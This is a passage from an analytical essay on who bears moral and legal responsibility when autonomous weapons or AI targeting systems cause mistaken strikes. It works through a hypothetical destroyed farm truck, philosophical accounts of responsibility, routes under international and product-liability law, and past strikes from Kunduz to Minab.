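One of Bo's examples is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that marks people as targets. A source told +972 Magazine that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. If Lavender marked the wrong man and the officer approved the strike, it is unclear whether the error was the human's or the machine's. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a mistake that a person makes but that the rest of the system made inevitable. She therefore assigns errors to the whole human-machine system.

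This is a convincing objection to Heller's forecast that the gap will shrink, but a less convincing answer to his main point, because showing that two gaps are hard to compare doesn't show that the new one is larger. And if an error is assigned to a whole system, the farmer still doesn't know which people in it he may blame. Bo also cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan that partly supports Heller. In the strikes they describe, targeting staff can feel that the commander pushed them into an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander can believe that he relied on good information. Even without AI, everyone can blame the deaths on poor intelligence.

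Neither side of the exchange gives much weight to the way software repeats errors. One soldier's mistake about a truck usually stays with that soldier, but a faulty update gives the same error to every unit that installs it, which could make the harm far greater. This repetition also weakens the excuse of ignorance, because the firm and the ministry can investigate after the first truck burns. If a tenth farmer loses his truck in the same way, somebody either knew of the fault or failed to set up a way to hear about it.

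### Accepting blame in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people could close the gap through a "moral gambit", in which those who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including what nobody can predict. They must do so freely and as individuals, with enough technical knowledge to understand the risk. Taddeo and Blanchard would permit the gambit only for non-lethal systems, because with a lethal one a person would be gambling with other people's lives. The strike in the example probably wouldn't qualify, since military trucks normally have drivers who could be killed.

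In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) doubts that armed forces would hold anyone to such a promise. His example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders could stop a prosecution and had little reason to pursue an investigation that might cast doubt on their own judgement. If armed forces treat widely reported deaths this way, they seem unlikely to be stricter about damage from a non-lethal robot. His evidence is mostly American, and a different system of military justice might do better.

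Chomanski also worries that if the gambit worked, decision-makers could refuse to use a weapon that would have saved lives, because they would be blamed for a mistake but not for a delay. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s. A team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, but a supervisor who found the data compelling refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski concedes that armies reward action more than drug regulators do. Excessive leniency therefore seems the more likely failure.

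A more basic problem with the gambit is that volunteering for blame doesn't obviously make anyone deserve it. An officer who says "blame me for anything that goes wrong" has taken on a useful duty to explain and make amends. But if the weapon fails even though he took every reasonable step to prevent that failure, his promise doesn't make the accident his wrongdoing. And an operator who would damage his career by refusing hasn't meaningfully volunteered.

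### Sharing responsibility across the group

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that unpredictability creates no gap in moral responsibility, even if it creates a legal one. He holds that politicians and commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are morally responsible for any unjust harm that results, because they knew or should have known what they were doing. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

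He calls this joint responsibility and illustrates it with a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video from several angles and correctly concludes that the soldier is right. The commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The killing is a joint action. Each participant is responsible for their own part, and together they are responsible for the killing.

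The crew in this example know what they are doing together, and they are targeting the right man. In the farmer's case, the engineers and the planner may never have heard of one another. They share an aim only in the loose sense that they all want the drones to hit military trucks, and it isn't clear that someone who labelled pictures months earlier acts jointly with the commander. Miller's argument also relies heavily on "should have known". He holds an operator responsible for failing to override a weapon when procedures require it, so if the procedures give no guidance about target matches in dust, we must again ask who wrote them.

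Collective responsibility is the different idea that a group itself can deserve blame, over and above its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and has control over what it chooses. A defence ministry plausibly meets these conditions, since it has procedures for gathering evidence, making decisions and correcting them. The firm, the ministry and the unit probably don't meet them as a group, because no common procedure turns their separate choices into one decision. So the farmer could blame the ministry for how it handled updates, but perhaps could not blame all three as a group for the strike. Critics object that sanctions on a group can burden members who had no say in what it did, which is a reason to choose the sanctions carefully but hardly a reason to excuse the ministry.

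Luciano Floridi goes further and assigns responsibility without looking for fault. In his account of distributed morality, many harmless actions can combine into a harmful one, and everyone whose action contributed is responsible for the result. The purpose is to give everyone in the network a reason to be more careful next time, not to punish them. In the truck case, the picture labellers, engineers, testers, planner, commander and operator would all have a reason to find out what went wrong and help repair it.

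Floridi's approach may well be a good way to improve a system, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame, which is the question Matthias and Sparrow raised with the responsibility gap. It also requires someone to reconstruct who contributed, which is hard when the firm and the military both keep secrets. And if everyone bears full responsibility, a labeller who followed instructions is as responsible as the official who wrote them, which seems unfair.

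### Who had the duty to check?

Patrick Taylor Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, starts with institutions rather than individuals. He argues that people are responsible when a fair institution has assigned them responsibility, much as a fair tax system determines who owes what. He supports this with the example of a drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and kills somebody in a split second. The commander couldn't have processed the sensor data in time to intervene, so it would be unfair to make him bear the whole burden. Others, including the people who designed the drone, tested it and wrote the doctrine for its use, had far more time to think.

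Smith also separates the ways people answer for a failure. The company might have to compensate the victims, the commander's career might suffer, and others might face prosecution or public disapproval. To divide these consequences fairly, he borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which people choose the rules as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Someone who could be either a young lieutenant or a company executive wouldn't agree to rules that made the lieutenant bear all the consequences.

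Smith has taught military ethics to future officers, who learn that they must prevent atrocities. He has also seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics. These simulations indirectly influence what the military buys and how it fights, but they contain no civilians. The consultants contribute so indirectly to any later death that they are hardly blamed as individuals, while the lieutenant who uses the resulting equipment takes the full blame.

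One objection is that an institution can assign penalties to people who have done nothing wrong. A rule that always punished the youngest lieutenant would leave no formal gap in responsibility, but it would be unjust. Smith replies that the assignment must be fair, but he doesn't specify in detail what a fair one would be. In practice, the rules also come from ministers, generals and contractors who know which positions they themselves hold.

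On the evidence above, I think his account is still the most useful of the replies, because assigning people duties changes what they can deserve blame for.

A driver who runs a red light can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know the rule, because drivers are expected to know it. Similarly, if standing instructions had required a named officer to test each update in dust and poor light before a mission, and he had skipped the test, he would be culpable. Without that instruction, he only did what everyone else did.

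Many apparent gaps in blame therefore result from how an institution assigned duties, or from its failure to assign them. One test is whether someone could reasonably have made a check that would have caught the error. If a morning's trial flight would have shown that the new software confused water tanks with military trucks, the ministry could have assigned someone to fly it. Blame may then fall on the officials responsible for assigning duties, though many people may have shared that responsibility too.

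If no feasible check would have caught the error and the risk was worth taking, nobody deserves blame, and no assignment of duties can change that. This can happen without machines too, and the farmer still has some claim. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* includes the argument that a society can prevent a repetition by repairing the software, and can honour a victim through a ritual such as a funeral, even when there is nobody to punish. A ritual would do little for a farmer who has lost his truck, but the ministry could still explain what happened, pay for a new truck, and make sure the next unit hears about the fault before it launches.

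## Whom can the law hold to account?

The ministry may decide to pay for the farmer's truck out of decency. Whether anyone can make it pay, or put somebody on trial, is a legal question. Lawyers can pursue the state, the people who launched the drones, their commander, or the firm that trained the software, and they have to prove something different in each case. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examine the routes through international law for SIPRI. (Boulanin's four reasons why accountability is difficult come from this study, and its lead author is the Marta Bo who later replied to Heller.)

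### The state

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in articles that it finished in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but most lawyers think they reflect customary law. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold:

1. An act or omission breaches one of the state's international obligations.
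2. That act or omission is attributable to the state.

The state must then stop the breach if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for that, and make full reparation.

In the farmer's case, the conduct of most of the people involved is easy to attribute to the state. The planner, the commander and the operator belong to the armed forces, so their conduct counts as the state's, even if they exceed their orders. The same is true of the ministry's testers, buyers and lawyers.

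The firm's status is less clear. A private company's conduct is not normally the state's, but it becomes so if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The state would probably be responsible for the conduct of a contractor's engineer who steers drones from the operations room on an officer's orders, but probably not for that of a firm that sells the same recogniser to six countries. Bo and colleagues point out that the state can also be responsible for its own failures in dealing with a firm, for example if it bought a weapon without a proper legal review. In the farmer's case the firm's status hardly matters, because soldiers installed the update and launched the drones.

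The 2001 articles on state responsibility don't require anyone to have been at fault, unless the obligation that the state broke does. An international tribunal could find that the state failed to take feasible precautions because nobody tested the new software in dust, without deciding whether the test team, the procurement officials or the unit should have done it. Some experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted offer a good answer to the problem of many hands. They speak of a "meta-responsibility", meaning that the state must organise its chain of command so that someone does each of the things the law requires.

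There still has to be a breach. If the conduct at every step met the legal standard, combining the steps doesn't make it unlawful.

The farmer also can't bring the claim himself. His own state ordinarily has to do it, and it may have more pressing disputes with a country it is fighting. Suing the attacking state in his own country's courts won't help him much either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled in a case between Germany and Italy that a state keeps its immunity from foreign courts over harm its armed forces do during an armed conflict.

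A third country that supplied the drones could share responsibility only if it knowingly helped the attacker commit a wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also have intended to help. A supplier that expected the drones to hit military trucks would not be responsible on either view.

### Does an honest mistake break the law?

Whether the state owes anything depends mostly on how to read the rule in Additional Protocol I that civilian objects shall not be "the object of attack". Governments have not settled this. On a narrow reading, the commander didn't break the rule, because he meant to attack a military truck and was wrong about which truck that was. On a broad reading, the attack broke the rule because the drones hit a civilian truck, whatever he believed.

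Switzerland told the CCW's expert group in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a weapon malfunctions or does something unexpected. The United States told the same group in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or a malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". These positions are closer than they look, because Switzerland was referring only to unlawful acts and the United States did not excuse carelessness before the malfunction. If they disagree at all, it is about cases in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still hit a civilian.

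Most of the argument is therefore about what proper care means. Some experts would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information he had at the time. If he had read the firm's warning about dust, he might have waited an hour for better light. But if the warning was in a file at the ministry, he might have launched as this one did. The state could still be at fault for not passing the warning on, since the duty to take precautions binds the state as well as the officer.

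The Protocol also has a rule for doubt: an attacker who isn't sure whether a person or object is civilian must presume that it is. How much doubt triggers the presumption is unsettled, and software makes this worse. Suppose the recogniser gave the farmer's truck an 80% probability of being military, but its designers chose to show the operator only the word "match". He would have had no doubt, though seeing "80%" would have given him some reason to doubt. A state shouldn't be able to escape the rule by designing a screen that hides uncertainty from its soldiers.

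The ICRC's demand that users verify targets before launch would make a breach much easier to find. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because only people can make the legal assessments and no person intervenes afterwards. The paper compares this with landmines, where a protocol to the CCW applies several rules from the moment somebody lays the mine. The user must therefore be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This assessment must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

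On this view, the commander needed good grounds at launch for thinking that no civilian truck on eight square kilometres of farmland would look like a military one, so the convincing match at 5:40 doesn't help him. He would probably fail this test, because farmers get up early and the firm had said that the software was worse at dawn. The ICRC acknowledges that others take a different view of when an attack starts, and its paper expressly leaves accountability aside.

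A claimant might also argue that the weapon itself was unlawful because nobody could direct it at a specific military objective. The ICRC thinks this is likely for complex swarms that use machine learning and show emergent behaviour, since a commander could know their effects only as probabilities. This reasoning fits the five drones poorly, because they learn nothing in flight and combine their readings by a fixed rule. An error rate alone doesn't settle whether a weapon is indiscriminate. Bo and colleagues consider one that fails to identify its target 5% of the time, and they find no answer in IHL that would hold in every setting.

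### The commander and the operator

A prosecutor has a harder job than a state with a claim. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Applied to the strike, the prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. a person carried out the attack, ordered it or took part in some other way that Article 25 lists;
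2. the object of the attack was civilian;
3. the person intended to attack a civilian object;
4. the attack was part of an international armed conflict, and the person knew of the facts that made it one.

The fourth element is easily met in a war between two countries, though the Statute has no matching crime of attacking civilian objects in a civil war. The farmer's survival doesn't matter, since the crime doesn't require any particular damage.

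The commander's order looks like the right kind of act, though Bo reports that the legal scholar Paola Gaeta doubts whether an attack that results from a software failure is the commander's act at all. The operator who launched the drones is in a similar position. A charge that he failed to stop them would meet a different obstacle, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute considered a general rule on crimes by omission but couldn't agree on one.

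The case would fail on the third element. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Neither the commander nor the operator meant to hit a farmer or thought it would happen.

Repeated use makes this less straightforward. If all five drones must agree and one fifth of their error has a shared cause, they wrongly attack about one civilian truck in a hundred. A commander who expects one farmer on the road can reasonably think that nothing will happen. But suppose that over a year his drones come across 500 civilian trucks. If the errors are independent from one truck to the next, the probability of at least one mistaken strike is

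$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

A commander who orders enough drone attacks can be practically certain that one will destroy some civilian's truck, though not whose or when. A defence lawyer would reply that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that each attack taken alone was very likely to be lawful. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise every army that fights for long enough would be treated as intending the harm it causes by accident. Under this reading, a commander can be almost sure of doing harm and still lack the intent that the Statute requires.

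### Is it enough to take the risk knowingly?

Suppose the commander had heard at 5:10 that farmers use the road at dawn, shrugged, and launched anyway, not wanting to hit a farmer and not sure that he would. Lawyers in common-law countries would call this recklessness. Many civil-law systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harm and accepts it.

Whether that makes him a war criminal depends on the treaty. Additional Protocol I requires certain attacks to be "wilful" to count as war crimes, and the ICRC's commentary says this includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. International tribunals have agreed. Article 30 of the Rome Statute mentions only intent and knowledge, and many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough. Others argue that "intentionally" in the article on war crimes has its own meaning, which might include *dolus eventualis*.

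A commander who recklessly burns an empty civilian truck may escape liability under both treaties. The Rome Statute protects civilian objects but seems to require intent. The Protocol may accept recklessness, but it treats an unlawful attack of this kind as a grave breach only if it kills or seriously injures someone, such as the truck's driver. National law can cover such cases, and some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence. Elsewhere, a careless officer might face disciplinary measures.

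Even where the law covers recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew. Bo and colleagues found disagreement over whether he must understand how the software works internally, or only what it is likely to do in the attack he is planning. They think it unrealistic to expect everybody to know everything, so a user may assume that the people involved at earlier stages tested the weapon in good faith. This is sensible, but it gives the commander a strong defence, since he can point to the ministry's approval. The weapon's manual is probably the best evidence against him. If it contains the warning "do not use in dust" and he launched the weapon in dusty conditions, he can hardly claim that he didn't see the risk.

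No one had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system when Bo wrote in 2025. She expects future cases to concern failures to supervise more than orders to attack, and foreseen risks more than intended harm. She also warns against convicting whoever sat nearest to the machine, as has happened to pilots whose aircraft were mostly flying themselves. In the farmer's case, that would be the operator, who had the least influence over how the drones told one truck from another.

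### Command responsibility

Prosecutors have another way to reach superiors. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible when:

1. forces under his effective command and control commit a crime that the Court can try;
2. he knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known that they were committing it or about to;
3. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress it, or to hand the matter to the authorities;
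4. the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.

Civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, get more protection. They can be held responsible only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

Article 28 is tempting to apply to autonomous weapons because its "should have known" standard is close to negligence, which is much easier to prove than intent. If the five drones counted as the commander's forces, the firm's warning might be enough to convict him.

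Drones can't commit a war crime, because a war crime requires a guilty mind and software has none. Legally, then, there is no crime that their commander failed to prevent or punish. The title of legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sums up the difficulty.

Treating the human operator as the subordinate doesn't make the commander liable either. The operator made an honest mistake, which isn't a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish, is also in doubt, because with the link jammed the commander might have lost any ability to stop the drones as soon as they left.

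Article 28 works well enough if a person does something criminal with the machine. Suppose the operator had seen on the video that the truck was carrying a water tank, realised that it belonged to a farmer, and let the strike continue because he didn't care. If he had done this before, and the commander had heard about it and said nothing, both could be guilty.

Extending command responsibility to count an autonomous weapon as a subordinate would make the commander a war criminal for negligence alone, even though nobody in the chain intended a crime. Article 28's low standard is acceptable because somebody else has already committed a serious offence. If the law is to punish commanders for careless use of a weapon, it would be more honest to create a specific offence for it.

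### Can a prosecutor reach the engineers?

The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it can try the engineers and executives of a firm that develops military AI, but not the firm itself. The obvious charge is aiding and abetting, which under Article 25 of the Rome Statute includes providing the means for a crime.

Charging someone as an accomplice requires a crime by someone else, and in the farmer's case there isn't one. The Statute also requires the accomplice to help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An executive who knows that his customer attacks villages, but only wants the next contract, might escape conviction on a strict reading of those words. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter, requiring only that accomplices knew they were helping.

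Timing, often cited as a further obstacle, matters less for accomplices than it first seems. War crimes need a connection with an armed conflict, and engineers may have trained the software years before there was one. The main crime has to take place during the conflict, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that help could come before it. In the farmer's case, the night-before update arrived during a war anyway.

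Timing is a bigger problem when the engineer is the main culprit. He might, for example, secretly train the recogniser to mark farm trucks as military because he hates the people who live across the border. Article 25 covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one, so the engineer could be liable though the commander suspected nothing. But if he did all this in peacetime and then changed jobs, there was no armed conflict for his conduct to be connected with. A court would have to decide whether the later war is enough.

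A prosecutor who charged the official responsible for the weapon's legal review would face the same difficulties. Gaeta has suggested that a serious failure in that job could make the official criminally responsible, and Bo mentions this possibility among the open questions.

### Suing the firm

A civil suit doesn't require proof of a war crime. In many countries, a person harmed by a product can sue its manufacturer by showing that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The farmer might argue that the design was bad because a few thousand more pictures of trucks in dust would have prevented the error, and that the firm should have tested its update outdoors before sending it to a unit at war.

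The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes claims over software easier, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects that its own updates introduce. The directive excludes damage to property that people use only for work, so a farm truck might not be covered.

In the United States the firm has a strong shield. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and so wouldn't open against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if:

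1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, and that the government should make them. It also reasoned that contractors who had to pay for those choices would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

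This test is hard to apply to a learned recogniser. Officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody specified the millions of numbers inside the model that determine what it classifies as a truck. The ministry set a score for the model to reach. If that counts as a reasonably precise specification, the firm is protected for almost anything the software does while still scoring well. The farmer has a better chance with a claim based on the update, because no official had approved the new version in any detail.

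The firm warned its customer about dust, which helps its legal position. But the duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a firm that tests less has less to disclose. That is a poor incentive for makers of software whose worst faults are found only by looking for them.

People hit by a weapon have even less chance of a successful claim than the family of Boyle, who died in an accident. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives of some of them sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime, and the court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of care to the people at whom the military directs force, even if it does so by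 mistake. The farmer's case is the same, with a truck in place of the airliner.

### Three proposals for reform

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has the most ambitious proposal. In *War Torts* (2022) she argues that the law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap, because nobody has to compensate civilians for harm that was lawful but unintended. Equipment errors, data errors, user errors and bad communication also compound one another, so looking for a single culprit can be pointless. She proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not they broke the law. The farmer would need to show only that the drones belonged to the state and that they destroyed his truck.

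Paying for every mistake would also give the ministry a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose each truck is worth $20,000 and the drones meet 1,000 civilian trucks a year. With an error rate of 1%, the ministry can expect to pay for ten trucks, or $200,000. If a heat sensor lowers the rate to 0.1%, the ministry can expect to pay for one, or $20,000. The sensor would therefore save the ministry money if it costs less than $180,000 a year.

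The same calculation shows the problem with relying on money. If the trucks are old and worth $2,000 each, the sensor is worth only a tenth as much, though the farmers are no less deserving. Compensation for deaths could have the same problem if it were based on local earnings. States might also treat payment as a licence to be careless, or deny that the drones were theirs. The biggest objection is political, because the countries that carry out most strikes would have to agree to pay for them and have little reason to do so. Compensation is still clearly the best of the proposals for helping the farmer, because it doesn't depend on what anybody was thinking at 5:40.

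A second group of lawyers would rather punish people for taking unjustified risks. States could write a war crime of indiscriminate attack that expressly covers recklessness, since neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute clearly defines one for breaches of the duty to distinguish. Bo and colleagues urge states to clarify the standards of knowledge and care they expect, but don't draft such a crime. It would cover the commander who shrugged at 5:10. But every attack carries some risk to civilians, so a court would have to decide which risks were unjustified, and after a death almost any risk looks excessive. The crime could also discourage commanders from asking questions, because only a person who knows about a risk can be reckless.

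The third proposal would require the military to name an accountable person before each use. It responds to a disagreement that Bo and colleagues describe. Some experts think IHL needs one person, usually the commander, to answer for the decision to use the weapon, while others regard compliance as the work of a group. Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute explains that the military must settle this early because, after a strike, a commander can't find a human decision that the design never called for. He wants legal reviewers to be able to say, before a drone group flies, where a person exercises judgement in each of its modes. Records would help too, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the draft rules from Geneva include a traceability requirement.

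Naming an officer on a form doesn't give him control. If he had ten minutes, no test range and no access to the software, he would only be the person everyone had agreed to blame. The duty makes sense only if he can also refuse to launch. It can't replace proof of guilt in a criminal court, so it is better suited to disciplinary cases.

| Route | Whom it reaches | What someone must show | Where it fails in the farmer's case |
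|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The attacking state | Conduct attributable to the state that breaches IHL | An honest and careful mistake may not be a breach; his own state has to bring the claim |
| War crime (Articles 25 and 30) | Commander, operator, perhaps planner | A person directed an attack at a civilian object and intended to | Everyone thought the truck was military |
| Command responsibility (Article 28) | Commander or civilian superior | Subordinates' crime, effective control, actual or expected knowledge, failure to prevent or punish | No human subordinate committed a crime |
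| Aiding and abetting | Engineers and executives, but not the firm | Someone else's crime, and help for the purpose of facilitating it | There was no crime, and the firm wanted to hit military trucks |
| Product liability | The firm | A defect that caused the damage | American law protects contractors and bars claims over combat; elsewhere he may never see the software |
| War torts (proposed) | The attacking state | Its weapon harmed a civilian | States haven't agreed to it, and may deny the strike |
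| Crime of reckless attack (proposed) | Commander or planner | Conscious and unjustified risk | Nobody may have told the commander about dust |
| Named accountable person (proposed) | The named officer | Neglect of a duty that he was able to perform | Nobody had the job of checking the update |

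## Who has been held to account after mistaken strikes?

The law gives the farmer few good claims, but armed forces can discipline people, pay victims and change procedures without a court. Five mistaken strikes show how they have used that freedom. The strikes hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, an airliner over Tehran in 2020, a family's car in Kabul in 2021, an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024 and a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

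Most of these weapons were not autonomous. Aircrew aimed the gunship's weapons in Kunduz, operators steered the drones over Kabul and Gaza, soldiers fired the missiles at the airliner, and the cruise missiles at Minab flew to a target that people had approved. The cases are evidence of how institutions treat an error that many people shared, and any lesson about autonomous weapons must be inferred from them.

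### Two American inquiries with opposite results

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship killed 42 people when it fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the region, published its investigation in April 2016.

The crew had taken off early for an emergency, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. A radio failure then cut the aircraft's data link. After evading a missile, the crew flew a wider circle, where their aiming system was less accurate. The coordinates of their intended target led them to an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description and found the hospital. The special forces commander who cleared the attack could see neither building. Before firing, the crew read the hospital's coordinates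 to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that those coordinates were on the no-strike list.

Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures, such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal charge. The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but Centcom's commander said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million towards rebuilding. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the destruction and asked for an independent international inquiry, but none took place.

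The same military punished nobody for the Kabul strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that the crew and analysts had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours, expecting an attack like the airport bombing three days earlier. They thought the containers he was loading held explosives, but the containers probably held water. Said attributed the strike to confirmation bias, mistakes in execution and poor communication. He called it an honest mistake and found no violation of the law, although in hindsight the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch.

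Lieutenant General Said left decisions about discipline to the chain of command. The generals in charge of Centcom and of special operations recommended no punishment, and the defence secretary agreed. The head of Ahmadi's aid organisation asked how the military could kill ten people and hold no one accountable.

The Kunduz investigators found people who had broken specific rules, while Said found only people who had reasoned badly together. That probably explains much of the difference in accountability. It is an uncomfortable result for the victims, because a military with vague procedures will find fewer people who broke them.

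The Kabul strike led the Pentagon to launch a programme in 2022 to map where civilians are and study the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

### The one criminal trial

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

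Iranian accident investigators said in their final report of March 2021 that soldiers had moved a Tor air-defence unit and failed to realign it with north, leaving it off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be flying towards Tehran. The operator tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the coordination centre. He fired without the required approval.

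Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, had a forensic team examine the case. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner, but it blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open to civilian flights on such a night and for poor control of their air defences. The Iranian report concentrates on the crew and the Canadian one on the people who put the crew in that position, so both can be right.

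In April 2023, a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the Tor missile system to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. An association of the victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that protected the senior commanders. Iran offered $150,000 for each person killed. Several governments whose citizens died have since taken Iran to the International Court of Justice.

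Some families sued in Canada, whose law removes immunity from states it lists as supporters of terrorism. An Ontario judge awarded the relatives of six victims 107 million Canadian dollars against Iran, though such awards are hard to collect. In 2024 another Ontario judge held the airline liable too, because it had let the flight leave without properly assessing the risk.

### Dismissals after four days

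On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The Israeli military published its findings within four days. A drone crew thought they had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, and after the convoy left its warehouse they mistook the cars for Hamas vehicles. The charity had agreed its movements with the military, but the details hadn't reached the people directing the strike. The drone's camera couldn't show the logos on the car roofs at night.

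The military dismissed two officers, a colonel and a major, for breaking its procedures. It reprimanded three senior officers, including the head of its Southern Command. World Central Kitchen called for an independent commission because the military was investigating itself.

One of the dead was Australian, and Australia sent its retired air force chief, Mark Binskin, to review the case. In August 2024 he reported that failed controls and misidentification had caused the strikes, and that they had not deliberately targeted the charity. He thought armed local guards on the convoy had probably added to the confusion. Israel's military prosecutors were then still deciding whether to open a criminal case.

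### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died. Other death tolls range from 168 to nearly 200, and no one has produced a final count.

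The United States has published no report on the strike. Most public information about its inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's story as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Most later articles repeat that story, so they add little independent support.

By this account, the error was years old. The building stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted play markings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others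 reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry.

The war plan then left little time to check the target again. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team examined the site. Such a review was usual but not required, and the officials couldn't say whether it would have caught the mistake. It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

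### What part did AI play?

Staff entered the school, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. It came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

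Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A Pentagon official said in a statement published by NDTV that the military's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

These accounts are compatible, because software can work as its contract describes while its users believe it does more. Without AI, the school would still have been listed in the database as a naval facility, and people had already missed the error several times. The more plausible criticisms of AI are that it helped people work too fast to check again and gave them the impression that something else was checking.

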